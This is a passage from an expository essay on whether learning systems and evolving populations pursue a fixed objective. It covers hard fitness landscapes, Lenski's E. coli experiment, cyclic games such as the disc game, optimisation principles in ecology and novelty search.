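This resembles the triviality argument about utility functions. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning will probably need an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the basis isn't arbitrary because memory and computing power limit what designers can build. This reply is convincing for a particular machine, but it also implies that whether learning ever ends depends on how much the learner can hold at once.

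### Small agents in a big world

The big world hypothesis centres on this dependence. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, credit the hypothesis to a 2024 paper by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton. Under this hypothesis, the world is so much larger than any agent in it that the agent may be unable to represent the best fixed solution. The agent should instead keep updating an approximate one, a strategy known as tracking. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, describe the problem as one of memory. A small agent can't store everything, so it has to decide what to take in, keep and discard.

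Suppose a courier delivers all over a city but can remember the streets of only one district at a time. The courier's objective, to deliver parcels quickly, never changes, and neither do the streets. Whenever the work moves to another district, the courier has to learn the streets there, even those learned before and since forgotten. A courier with a better memory could learn the whole city once and then stop learning.

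The last point suggests that a larger agent could escape the problem. Lewandowski and colleagues try to rule this out by treating the agent as part of its environment. They represent it as a program running inside a larger computation, such as Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent takes up a finite part of the grid, so it remains smaller than its environment however much it grows.

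They then give the agent a fixed objective called interactivity. In the version they implement, the score is how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that stops learning. The agent scores well by seeking experiences that it can learn to predict but couldn't predict without learning. In their experiments, the usual nonlinear deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained it, and larger ones sustained more of it.

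This is a good example of a fixed objective that leads to learning that never ends. But it is somewhat circular as support for the big world hypothesis, because an agent that stops learning does badly only because the objective directly rewards continued learning. The courier example is better evidence in this respect, because its objective rewards delivering parcels rather than learning itself.

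In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) consider when real systems have to keep learning. A checkers program that has solved the game does not, because further learning could not improve its results. The paper lists four reasons for a system to keep learning when its world exceeds its capacity. Three of them don't require a new objective: the system's own actions may change its situation, the world may change for other reasons, and new situations may appear. The fourth is that people may change the goal, which does require one.

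Behdin and colleagues give the example of the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that continued to learn as it matched drivers with passengers. They cite a report from the people who built the system that it added over $30 million a year in revenue. Every match moves a driver to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Behdin and colleagues identify this effect as the main reason the system has to keep learning, rather than any change in what Lyft wants.

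### A peak that evolution can't reach

Biologists often picture evolution as a walk on a fitness landscape. Each point is a genotype (a complete set of genes), neighbouring points differ by one mutation, and the height of a point is its fitness. Natural selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a local peak, where no single mutation would increase fitness. If the landscape is fixed and finite, it has at least one peak, so we might expect evolution to stop at one.

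Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, argues that reaching a local peak may take too long for the peak to matter. He distinguishes easy landscapes, where a population reaches a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where finding any local peak takes an infeasible amount of time. A population on a hard landscape can keep improving for as long as anyone could observe it.

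The argument builds on an earlier proof about the NK model, a standard mathematical model in which each of N genes has an effect on fitness that depends on K other genes. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) showed that when K is at least 2, some NK landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. At one step per generation and about 6.6 generations a day, a path of 2⁵⁰ steps would take over 400 billion years.

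Finding a local peak on NK landscapes with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of searches for a solution that no small change can improve. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class have no fast solution. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on every such landscape, even if it sometimes goes downhill.

A population can fail to reach the top of a fitness landscape in any reasonable time even if the landscape has only one peak. Kaznatcheev shows this for populations in which beneficial mutations arise rarely and spread one at a time. The landscapes he considers have no reciprocal sign epistasis, a pattern in which each of two mutations changes fitness in one direction when it occurs alone and in the opposite direction when the other is already present. Without this pattern, there are no separate peaks for a population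 to get stuck on.

These worst-case results show that hard landscapes exist, but they don't show that living things evolve on them. Kaznatcheev offers candidate examples, from single genes to complex organisms, but says it is an open empirical question how common hard landscapes are in nature.

Unlike the insatiable bandit, which has no best action, a hard but finite landscape has a highest point that a population could in principle reach. Strictly speaking, the process therefore has an endpoint, but an observer with a limited lifetime may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

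### Bacteria in a constant environment

The best-known experimental evidence on this question comes from a laboratory study of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The biologist Richard Lenski began the study on 24 February 1988 with 12 identical populations. The populations had passed 70,000 generations by 2019, according to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*.

The populations live in flasks at 37°C, where a small amount of glucose limits their growth. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations. Every 75 days they freeze a sample. The bacteria survive freezing, so researchers can later revive them and compete them against their descendants. They grow two strains together in the same medium and define relative fitness as the ratio of their growth rates.

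Wiser and colleagues (2013) used such competitions to follow fitness over 50,000 generations. They fitted two curves to average fitness w, where the ancestor has a fitness of 1 and t is the number of generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the equations:

hyperbolic curve: w = 1 + 0.7007t ÷ (t + 4431)

power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

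Both curves rise more slowly over time, but only the hyperbolic one has a ceiling, at about 1.70. The power law passes that level after about 52,000 generations and keeps rising. By this formula, the bacteria would reach twice the ancestor's fitness after about 286,000 generations, which would take well over a century, and three times its fitness after about 20 million.

Both curves fitted the data well, but the power law fitted much better. A stronger test was to fit the curves to early data alone, for example the first 20,000 generations, and predict the rest. The power law predicted the later improvement accurately, while the hyperbolic curve consistently underestimated it.

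Lenski and colleagues then extended the comparison to 60,000 generations, with more than 1,100 new competitions. They left out three of the 12 populations because the standard test no longer worked for them. One of these had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that the ancestor couldn't use. Average fitness rose in all nine remaining populations, both from 40,000 to 50,000 generations and from 50,000 to 60,000.

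| Change in average fitness, 40,000 to 60,000 generations | |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the hyperbolic curve | 1.3% |
| Predicted by the power law | 3.9% |
| Observed | 5.1% |

The observed gain was too large for the hyperbolic curve to be plausible. It was also somewhat larger than the power law predicted (p = 0.035, borderline significant), so the power law isn't exactly right either. But a nearby ceiling would have made the gain smaller than predicted.

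These measurements indicate overall improvement only if fitness is transitive. If later bacteria beat earlier ones but could lose to the ancestor, as in rock-paper-scissors, a series of wins would not show lasting improvement. An earlier study ran hundreds of competitions between samples from one of the populations and found no significant departure from transitivity. The new results also correlated well with predictions from the older competitions against the ancestor (0.82 across the nine populations).

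The slowing fitness curve in the *E. coli* experiment is weak evidence that the bacteria are on a hard landscape. Kaznatcheev argues that on such a landscape the advantage of nearby mutants must shrink according to a power law rather than exponentially, and he points to the same pattern in long-term experiments. But other mechanisms can also produce a power law. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model in which one arises because lineages with different beneficial mutations compete and because mutations tend to help less in bacteria that are already fitter. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that a slowing fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between competing models, including some in which mutations don't interact directly.

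The data also can't show that fitness will rise forever. A curve with a high enough ceiling could fit any finite record, and Lenski and colleagues say only that adaptation can continue indefinitely, or at least for a long time. A constant flask doesn't guarantee a fixed objective either, because the bacteria are part of one another's environment. If fitness depended strongly on which other bacteria were present, it would not be a fixed function of the genotype. But the checks on transitivity suggest that one scale of fitness described these nine populations well, and their fitness was still increasing on that scale after 60,000 generations.

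## When do learners that compete with each other share a single objective?

The bacteria in Lenski's flasks competed with one another. A mutant spread by outgrowing its neighbours, and the next mutant then had to outgrow it. Many artificial learners improve in a similar way, by training against each other or against copies of themselves. At any moment, each learner's objective is to do better against its current opponents. These objectives may or may not combine into a single objective for the whole process, and for some kinds of competition we can work out whether they do.

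### The symmetry test

Suppose two learners each control one number. The first changes x at the rate a(x, y), and the second changes y at the rate b(x, y). Together they move the point (x, y) across a plane, in the direction of the arrow (a, b). If these arrows are the gradient of a single function F, the two learners are jointly climbing F by the steepest route, even if neither has F as its goal.

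If F exists, then a = ∂F/∂x and b = ∂F/∂y. Differentiating a with respect to y and b with respect to x gives

∂a/∂y = ∂²F/∂y∂x = ∂²F/∂x∂y = ∂b/∂x

because the order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function. With more than two numbers, the same equality must hold for every pair, which means that the matrix of derivatives must be symmetric. The converse also holds in any region without holes. If the matrix is symmetric throughout, F exists, and we can compute its height at any point by adding up the slope along a path from a fixed starting point.

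This works because someone who walks in a loop on a hillside climbs exactly as far as they descend. So if the arrows add up to a net climb around some loop, they can't be the slope of any hill.

Suppose each learner follows the slope of its own payoff, u for the first and s for the second. The test then requires ∂²u/∂x∂y = ∂²s/∂x∂y. Teammates with the same payoff always pass. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, s = −u, so the condition becomes ∂²u/∂x∂y = 0. This holds only if neither player's best direction depends on what the other does, so opponents who have to respond to each other fail the test.

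Some competitors with different payoffs do share a function. In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Suppose ten drivers choose between a motorway, which always takes 10 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes n minutes if n cars use it. Define

potential = 10 × (cars on the motorway) + (1 + 2 + … + n)

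When a driver leaves the motorway to join n others on the narrow road, their journey changes from 10 minutes to n + 1, and the potential changes by the same amount. If the drivers start with five on each road, the potential is 65. Four motorway drivers then gain by switching in turn, which lowers the potential to 55, and after that nobody can gain by moving. The drivers have jointly minimised the potential, which none of them cares about, but their total travel time has risen from 75 minutes to 91.

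### The disc game

The simplest game in which learners go round in circles comes from Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Each agent is a point in a disc, and agent v = (v₁, v₂) playing against agent w = (w₁, w₂) scores

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

Agent v wins if the score is positive. The score is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent less than half a turn clockwise, except that the agent at the centre ties with everyone.

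In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself, and the improved agent then becomes the new opponent. For a fixed opponent w, the slope of the score with respect to v is (w₂, −w₁). Setting w equal to v gives the direction of self-play:

(v₂, −v₁)

This arrow is at right angles to the line from the centre, so the agent moves clockwise around the centre. The derivative of the arrow's first component with respect to v₂ is 1, and the derivative of its second component with respect to v₁ is −1. The matrix of derivatives therefore isn't symmetric, so self-play in this game doesn't follow the slope of any function.

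On a circle of radius 1, the slope has size 1 everywhere and points in the direction of travel. One lap therefore adds up to 2π (about 6.28) of apparent improvement, even though the agent finishes where it started.

Suppose the agent moves in steps of 0.01. (Steps of this size also push it outwards by about 3% per lap, which we can ignore.) Each new agent beats the one before it by 0.01. After about 157 steps the current agent beats the original by 1, but after 314 it only ties, and after 471 it loses by 1. After 628 steps it is the original agent again. Anyone who looked only at matches between successive agents would see a win every time.

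However, a process that fails the symmetry test may still have a direction. Suppose we change the disc game so that an agent loses points for being far from the centre:

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ − ½(v₁² + v₂²) + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

Self-play now follows (v₂ − v₁, −v₁ − v₂). This still fails the test, because the same two derivatives are still 1 and −1. But the squared distance from the centre, r² = v₁² + v₂², changes at the rate

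2v₁(v₂ − v₁) + 2v₂(−v₁ − v₂) = −2r²

so it falls until the agent reaches the centre. It is therefore a Lyapunov function. The agent spirals inwards to the best agent in this version of the game, although it doesn't take the steepest route down any function.

A cycle is much stronger evidence against a shared objective. In the original disc game, self-play always returns to its starting point, unless it starts at the centre, where it stays. As with the rock-paper-scissors line, a function that never falls during self-play must be constant around each circle, so no function can strictly rise.

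### Splitting a game in two

Most games are partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that we can split any symmetric zero-sum game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. "Symmetric" means that both players choose from the same set of agents, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). The proof also assumes that this set is compact and has a probability distribution over it.

To make the split, we rate each agent by its average score against all the agents, including a score of 0 against itself. The differences between ratings form the transitive part, and the rest of each score is the cyclic part. For example, suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. Their ratings are 1, 0 and −1.

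| Match | Score | Difference in ratings | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A against C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the last column, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each agent's leftover scores always average to zero. Every win is another agent's loss, so the average rating is zero, and the differences between an agent's rating and the others' ratings average to the agent's own rating. That rating is also its average score, so subtracting the differences from its scores leaves an average of zero.

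There is a version of the symmetry test for games too. If ratings explain every score, then for any three agents

φ(u, v) + φ(v, w) = φ(u, w)

In the example, the equation fails because 2 + 2 is not 1. Conversely, if the equation always holds, we can pick any agent as a reference and use each agent's score against it as its rating.

Players can sometimes be ranked even when a game has a cyclic part. The order A, B, C correctly predicts the winner of every match above, even though the margins don't add up. Balduzzi and colleagues define a transitive game as one in which the score equals the difference in ratings. They also define a looser class, "monotonic" games, in which the score need only increase with that difference.

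The split also depends on which agents we include. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves have a rating of zero. If we add a second copy of scissors, rock's rating becomes ¼ and paper's becomes −¼, although the rules haven't changed. A rating can therefore reflect which other agents are in the population as well as how good an agent is.

Self-play works well in transitive games because the choice of opponent doesn't affect which agent is best. If agent v's score against agent w is f(v) − f(w), where f gives each agent's rating, then the agent with the highest f does best against every opponent. The current objective changes whenever the opponent does, but f is a fixed outer objective.

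We could even train against one fixed opponent, but this causes a practical problem in games such as chess. The Elo rating system models the probability that v beats w as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant. Once α(f(v) − f(w)) reaches 10, the agent wins more than 99.99% of its games. The slope it learns from is then over 5,000 times smaller than it would be against an equal. Self-play solves this problem because it always provides an opponent of about the same strength.

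Balduzzi and colleagues call self-play an open-ended learning algorithm because it sets itself a series of objectives. That description is somewhat misleading for transitive games, where self-play climbs a fixed function and has an endpoint if that function has a maximum. Where the cyclic part of a game dominates, self-play may never stop, but it may also make no progress, as in the disc game.

### From the best agent to the best population

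If every agent loses to some other agent, it makes little sense to look for the best one. Balduzzi and colleagues propose improving a whole population instead. To compare two populations, P and Q, each side picks a mixture of its own agents, and the mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side can do better by changing its mixture alone. The relative performance of P against Q is the resulting average score:

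v(P, Q) = Σ φ(i, j) pᵢqⱼ

Here pᵢ and qⱼ are the weights that the two sides give to agents i and j. For example, if a win counts as 1, a population of rock and paper beats one of only rock by 1, because it can always play paper. In a monotonic game, the measure compares only the best agent on each side.

Balduzzi and colleagues also represent a population as a shape called a gamescape. Each agent's scores against every member of the population are the coordinates of a point, and the gamescape consists of these points and all their mixtures. It is a line segment for a transitive game and a triangle for rock-paper-scissors. Adding another copy of scissors leaves the triangle unchanged. If the mixtures available to one population include all those available to another, the first does at least as well against any opponent. They therefore recast learning as making the gamescape grow.

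One way to do this is to train each new agent against the population's own Nash mixture. If the new agent beats the mixture, the gamescape strictly grows. But this method can stop too early. In the disc game, an equal mixture of three agents spaced evenly around the centre behaves exactly like the agent at the centre, which ties with everyone. No new agent can beat this mixture, so training stops, even though agents nearer the edge would win by larger margins against opponents with a weakness.

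Their new algorithm, the rectified Nash response, avoids this problem. It trains each agent that has positive weight in the Nash mixture only against those members of the mixture that it beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock would train to beat scissors more reliably and ignore paper. In the disc game, this training pushes the three agents outwards and so enlarges the triangle. Training each agent on its weaknesses instead, against the agent that beats it, pulls all three inwards.

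The algorithm aims to increase what Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

d(P) = Σ max(φ(i, j), 0) pᵢpⱼ

where the weights p are those of the population's Nash mixture. It is zero if one agent beats all the others, so it doesn't reward agents for losing in new ways. For three evenly spaced agents on the unit circle it is about 0.29, and for three agents half as far out it is about 0.07. The weights change as the population does, so each round of training has a new objective.

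Balduzzi and colleagues tested the algorithm on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins the most areas wins the game. The division (6, 0, 4) beats (5, 5, 0), which beats (0, 4, 6), which beats (6, 0, 4). In the other game, differentiable Lotto, players place servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who mostly go to the nearest server.

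"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" compares algorithms on 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto, after the same number of calls to the training routine. The rectified Nash response outperformed the alternatives in both games across a wide range of call counts. Training against the Nash mixture did about as well as training against all earlier agents equally, and self-play did worst. In Lotto, only the rectified Nash response increased the area of the gamescape at every round.

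Self-play did worse partly because the comparison used only its final agent. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the agents it had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by less, and in Blotto it slightly outperformed both of the other alternatives. Keeping old agents may therefore improve results considerably. The budgets also left out the computation needed to play the agents against each other, which grows with the square of the population size. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the rectified Nash response may produce a huge number of narrow specialists if each agent can be beaten in a way that works against no other agent.

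Population performance only partly restores a fixed outer objective. If we choose a reference population R in advance, v(P, R) gives every population P a number, which can't fall as long as the algorithm only adds agents. This guarantee comes from keeping the old agents, and it holds even if the new ones are useless. The choice of R also affects the ranking. Rock scores higher than paper if R contains only scissors, but lower if R contains only rock. We can't avoid this choice by comparing populations directly, because populations that contain only rock, only paper and only scissors beat each other in a circle.

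We could choose R to be the set of all possible agents. The best possible result is then a tie, which a population achieves as soon as its mixtures include a Nash equilibrium of the whole game. This objective is fixed, but it has a maximum that a population can reach. In the disc game, three evenly spaced agents are enough to reach it, and the objective does not measure any growth of the gamescape after that.

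The size of the gamescape would measure this growth, but we can only calculate it for agents we have already found. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that seems outclassed may belong to a cycle whose other members haven't been found yet. So although "make the gamescape grow" is a fixed instruction, which we can use to predict which way the disc-game agents will move, nobody can say beforehand what following it will produce in a complicated game.

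### When evolution has an optimisation principle

Biologists face a similar problem, because a successful organism changes its rivals' environment. *When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) gives the exact conditions under which evolution still maximises a single function.

The function ρ(X, E) gives the long-run growth rate of a strategy X in an environment E. A strategy is any inherited way of living, and the environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. When everyone in a population uses the resident strategy Y, they produce an environment E(Y). The resident's long-run growth rate there is zero, because a population can't grow or shrink forever. A rare mutant strategy X can invade if ρ(X, E(Y)) is positive.

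An optimisation principle is a function ψ of the strategy that evolution maximises under any constraint on which strategies are available. Metz and colleagues prove that one exists exactly when there are functions ψ and φ (here a function of the environment, unrelated to the score in a game) such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign[ψ(X) + φ(E)]

Since the resident's growth rate is zero in its own environment, φ(E(Y)) = −ψ(Y). The condition therefore says that

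X invades Y if and only if ψ(X) > ψ(Y)

*Derivation of the "ecological" necessary and sufficient conditions* gives a short proof that considers two strategies at a time. Suppose evolution maximises a function ψ and only strategies X and Y are available. If ψ(X) is greater than ψ(Y), X must be able to invade Y, and Y must be unable to invade X. Applied to every pair, this means that an invader's growth rate must have the same sign as its ψ minus the resident's ψ. Conversely, if these signs always match, other strategies can invade any resident except one with the highest available ψ.

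Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* that a suitable function always exists if we drop the words "under any constraint". We could choose the function after seeing the outcome, as with the coin function, and they call such functions totally uninformative.

We can read φ as the quality of the environment. Each successful invasion raises ψ and therefore lowers φ, so evolution makes the environment as bad as possible for the organisms themselves. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle. For instance, if several kinds of algae need the same scarce nutrient and their numbers stabilise, the kind that can survive on the least of it wins.

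In *When does evolution Optimise?*, a set of slides on the same theorem, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann apply it to strains of a disease. Each infection causes

R = βS ÷ (m + crowding)

new infections, where β measures how easily the strain spreads and S is the number of susceptible hosts. The death rate of infected hosts is m, plus an extra amount due to crowding. A strain spreads if R is greater than 1, and a resident strain settles where R equals 1.

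Suppose first that only susceptible hosts cause crowding, and that the extra death rate equals S. A resident strain then leaves S = m ÷ (β − 1) susceptible hosts. R increases with S for every strain, so the strain that can survive on the fewest susceptible hosts wins, and we can take

ψ = (β − 1) ÷ m

A mild strain with β = 2 and m = 1 scores 1, and a severe strain with β = 4 and m = 5 scores 0.6. The mild strain leaves one susceptible host per unit of area, and at that density the severe strain has an R of 0.67. The severe strain leaves 1.67 susceptible hosts per unit of area, and at that density the mild strain has an R of 1.25. The mild strain therefore replaces the severe one and can't be displaced by it.

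Now suppose that infected hosts also cause crowding, so the extra death rate equals the total number of hosts. We also need the birth rate, so let susceptible hosts' births exceed their deaths by 6 per head before crowding and infection. The same two strains then give a different result.

| Resident strain | Susceptible hosts | All hosts | R of the other strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.25 | 3.50 | 1.06 |
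| Severe | 1.94 | 2.75 | 1.03 |

Each strain can now invade the other. The mild strain leaves more susceptible hosts, which helps the severe strain, and the severe strain leaves less crowding, which helps the mild one. No optimisation principle exists, because ψ would have to be higher for each strain than for the other. The environment now affects the strains through two numbers, and the strains differ in how sensitive they are to each.

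Strains can also lack a shared objective when the environment affects them through a single number. Suppose the extra death rate is S², so that additional susceptible hosts help a strain only up to a point. A strain with β = 3 and m = 2 leaves S at 1, and one with β = 5.5 and m = 7.5 leaves it at 2.5. Neither can invade the other, because each declines at the other's level of S. Whichever strain is established first stays, so again no ψ can predict the winner.

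These results closely parallel those for rated games. In a monotonic game, v beats w exactly when f(v) is greater than f(w), and with an optimisation principle, X invades Y exactly when ψ(X) is greater than ψ(Y). The main difference is that a zero-sum match can't have two winners or two losers, so only cycles (or ties that don't fit the ranking) can rule out a rating. In ecology, Gyllenberg and colleagues show that mutual invasion, mutual exclusion and rock-paper-scissors cycles each rule out an optimisation principle. They also prove that, under mild conditions, at least one of these patterns, or a version of it involving ties, occurs whenever no principle exists.

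An optimisation principle is also a stronger requirement than a Lyapunov function. Metz and colleagues explain that a Lyapunov function applies to a single model, whereas an optimisation principle must hold under every restriction on the available strategies. In the modified disc game, for example, self-play spirals into the centre if agents can be anywhere in the disc. But if we allow only agents at distance 1 from the centre, they all lose the same number of points for distance, and self-play goes round in circles again.

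Gyllenberg and colleagues regard optimisation principles as exceptional and suspect that they are common in textbooks because they make the mathematics easier. Still, biologists often predict organisms' behaviour successfully by assuming that it maximises fitness. Gyllenberg and colleagues explain that this works because a strategy that nothing can invade maximises fitness in the environment it has produced, so a biologist who measures that environment can predict the strategy. The method is much less useful for predicting the effects of a new fishing policy or a change in climate, because then the environment is also unknown. By the standard of the working test, describing behaviour as maximising fitness may therefore fit well and yet fail after a disturbance.

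### Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Some biologists have hoped to show more generally that natural selection always maximises fitness in some sense. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that no such universal principle has been established. He distinguishes versions of the claim by whether they concern a population's average fitness or individuals, and by whether they describe where evolution stops or which way it moves.

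The claims about average fitness have clear counterexamples. Suppose that animals meet in pairs and either share food or steal it. Two sharers get a fitness of 3 each, and two thieves get 1 each. When a thief meets a sharer, the thief gets 5 and the sharer gets 0. Thieves always do better than sharers in the same population, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1. Even this case has an optimisation principle, since we can set ψ to 1 for thieves and 0 for sharers. Evolution can therefore maximise a function while making every member of the population worse off, as with the drivers on the narrow road.

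Average fitness can fall even when an individual's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that worked well together, so fit parents may have less fit offspring. Birch cites P. A. P. Moran's 1964 model, in which two interacting genes cause average fitness to decline and evolution to stop far from any peak.

A theorem that R. A. Fisher published in 1930 seems to contradict these examples. In a version for separate generations, it states that

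partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

The additive variance is the part of the variation in fitness that we can attribute to the separate effects of individual genes. The "partial change" counts only the effect of changes in how common each gene is, and assumes that each gene's average effect on fitness stays the same. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem implies that this partial change is never negative, but fitness can still fall if the genes' average effects change.

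We can check this with the sharers and thieves, if we assume that offspring copy their parent. In a population with 90% sharers, average fitness is 2.89. After one generation, the share of thieves rises from 10% to about 16%. If sharers and thieves each kept their earlier fitness, the average would rise by 0.11, as the theorem predicts. But there are now fewer sharers to steal from, and average fitness falls by 0.07. The theorem makes the same kind of comparison as self-play in the disc game, where improvement is measured against an opponent that does not change.

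Birch considers a defence of the theorem by another philosopher, Samir Okasha, who argues that it describes natural selection in a constant environment. This defence requires a gene's environment to include all the other genes in the population. Birch replies that selection itself then changes the environment, so in the difficult cases the environment is never constant. This seems right. The theorem is true, but it doesn't provide a function that the population climbs.

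In his "formal Darwinism" project, the biologist Alan Grafen aims to prove links between changes in gene frequency and the choices of an ideal agent that tries to maximise its own fitness. He represents genetic change with a version of the Price equation, whose central term is the covariance between fitness and an inherited quantity. If individuals with more of the quantity tend to leave more offspring, this term raises the average quantity in the population.

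The strongest reply on Grafen's side is that behavioural ecologists usually claim that each organism behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness, given what the others do, not that the population maximises anything. A population of thieves fits this claim even if its average fitness falls, because each thief would do worse by sharing. Many of the counterexamples to rising average fitness therefore don't refute the claim.

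Birch objects that even this more modest claim doesn't always hold. People who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, but those with two copies have a serious blood disease. Children of two carriers may inherit two copies or none, so selection can't give everyone the fittest combination. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops like this one before reaching a final stop, where each organism is doing the best it can. Birch accepts that this may happen, but only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations arise, conditions that theory can't guarantee.

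Even if Grafen is right about individuals, his result wouldn't give them a shared objective. Each organism's best strategy depends on the others, so the strategy that maximises fitness changes as the population changes. In the disc game, the agent at the centre can't improve against a copy of itself, so it satisfies the claim about individuals. But self-play that starts anywhere else circles around the centre and never reaches it.

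Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions. The theorem of Metz and colleagues gives such conditions, and the nine *E. coli* populations that fitted a single scale of fitness may well meet them. The population that evolved to feed on citrate as well as glucose is less likely to, because bacteria that can live on two foods may affect each other in more than one way.

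## Does searching for novelty follow a hidden objective?

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, rewards only doing something different, whereas self-play and natural selection reward doing better than a rival. It is probably the best-known algorithm whose inventors describe it as having no objective. But it still scores every candidate and favours those with the highest scores, so it looks a lot like optimisation.

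### How novelty search works

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms keep a population of candidates, such as neural networks that steer robots, and in each round make slightly altered copies of the ones that score best. The score usually measures progress towards a goal. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) replace it with a measure of novelty and keep the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

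The designer first chooses how to describe a candidate's behaviour. Lehman and Stanley describe a robot in a maze only by where it stops, so two robots that get stuck in the same corner count as behaving identically, even if they took different routes.

The algorithm also keeps an archive, which stores behaviours that were very novel when they first appeared. To score a new behaviour x, it finds the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population, μ₁ to μₖ, and averages their distances from x:

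ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) ÷ k

If the score is above a set threshold, x joins the archive.

Suppose three robots have stopped 0, 1 and 2 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A robot that stops at 3 metres scores (1 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.5, while one that stops at 1.5 metres scores only 0.5. But once two robots have stopped at 3 metres, another that stops there scores 0. The current objective keeps changing because each success lowers the score for repeating the same behaviour.

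### Deception

Lehman and Stanley look for a goal by ignoring it because objective functions can be deceptive. They call a function deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows it won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

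Their main experiment uses simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot has sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and a neural network turns the readings into movements. One version of the algorithm scores a robot by how close to the goal it stops, measured in a straight line. Both mazes have dead ends that finish near the goal, so this version rewards robots for entering them. In the harder maze, a robot has to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal. A second version scores novelty, and a third assigns random scores.

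| Runs that solved the maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while rewarding closeness to the goal took about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing robots at random. (A later passage in the same paper gives 4 rather than 3 for closeness in the hard maze.)

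Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. At first it rewarded the robot for falling over in new ways, but eventually the only way to do something new was to stay upright. Over 50 runs, its robots travelled 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance.

Later maze experiments found similar results. Lehman and Stanley cite a 2009 replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret that used a different evolutionary algorithm. Rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports that novelty search and a related method that rewards behaviour for departing from a prediction both did much better than the alternatives.

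These results are strong evidence against one objective function, but not against all of them. If the score measured distance along the corridors rather than in a straight line, the dead ends would no longer score well. But a designer who could compute that distance would already know the way through the maze. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) hypothesises that most ambitious objectives have this problem, because the steps that lead to them don't resemble them. That seems plausible, but it concerns which objective functions people can write down in advance, rather than which ones exist.

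Pursuing an objective can also produce novelty. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) proposes Sugar Search, which relies on an objective function and rewards in the environment to produce novelty without defining it. The method gave competitive results on mazes identical to Lehman and Stanley's.

### Is novelty itself an objective?

Lehman and Stanley write in "Abandoning Objectives" that novelty search "explicitly maximizes novelty", but they deny that the search has a destination. In "Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives", they explain that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm aims at a point, or a set of points, in the space of candidates. Natural evolution doesn't aim at any particular organism, and mathematics has no final theory that everyone is working towards.

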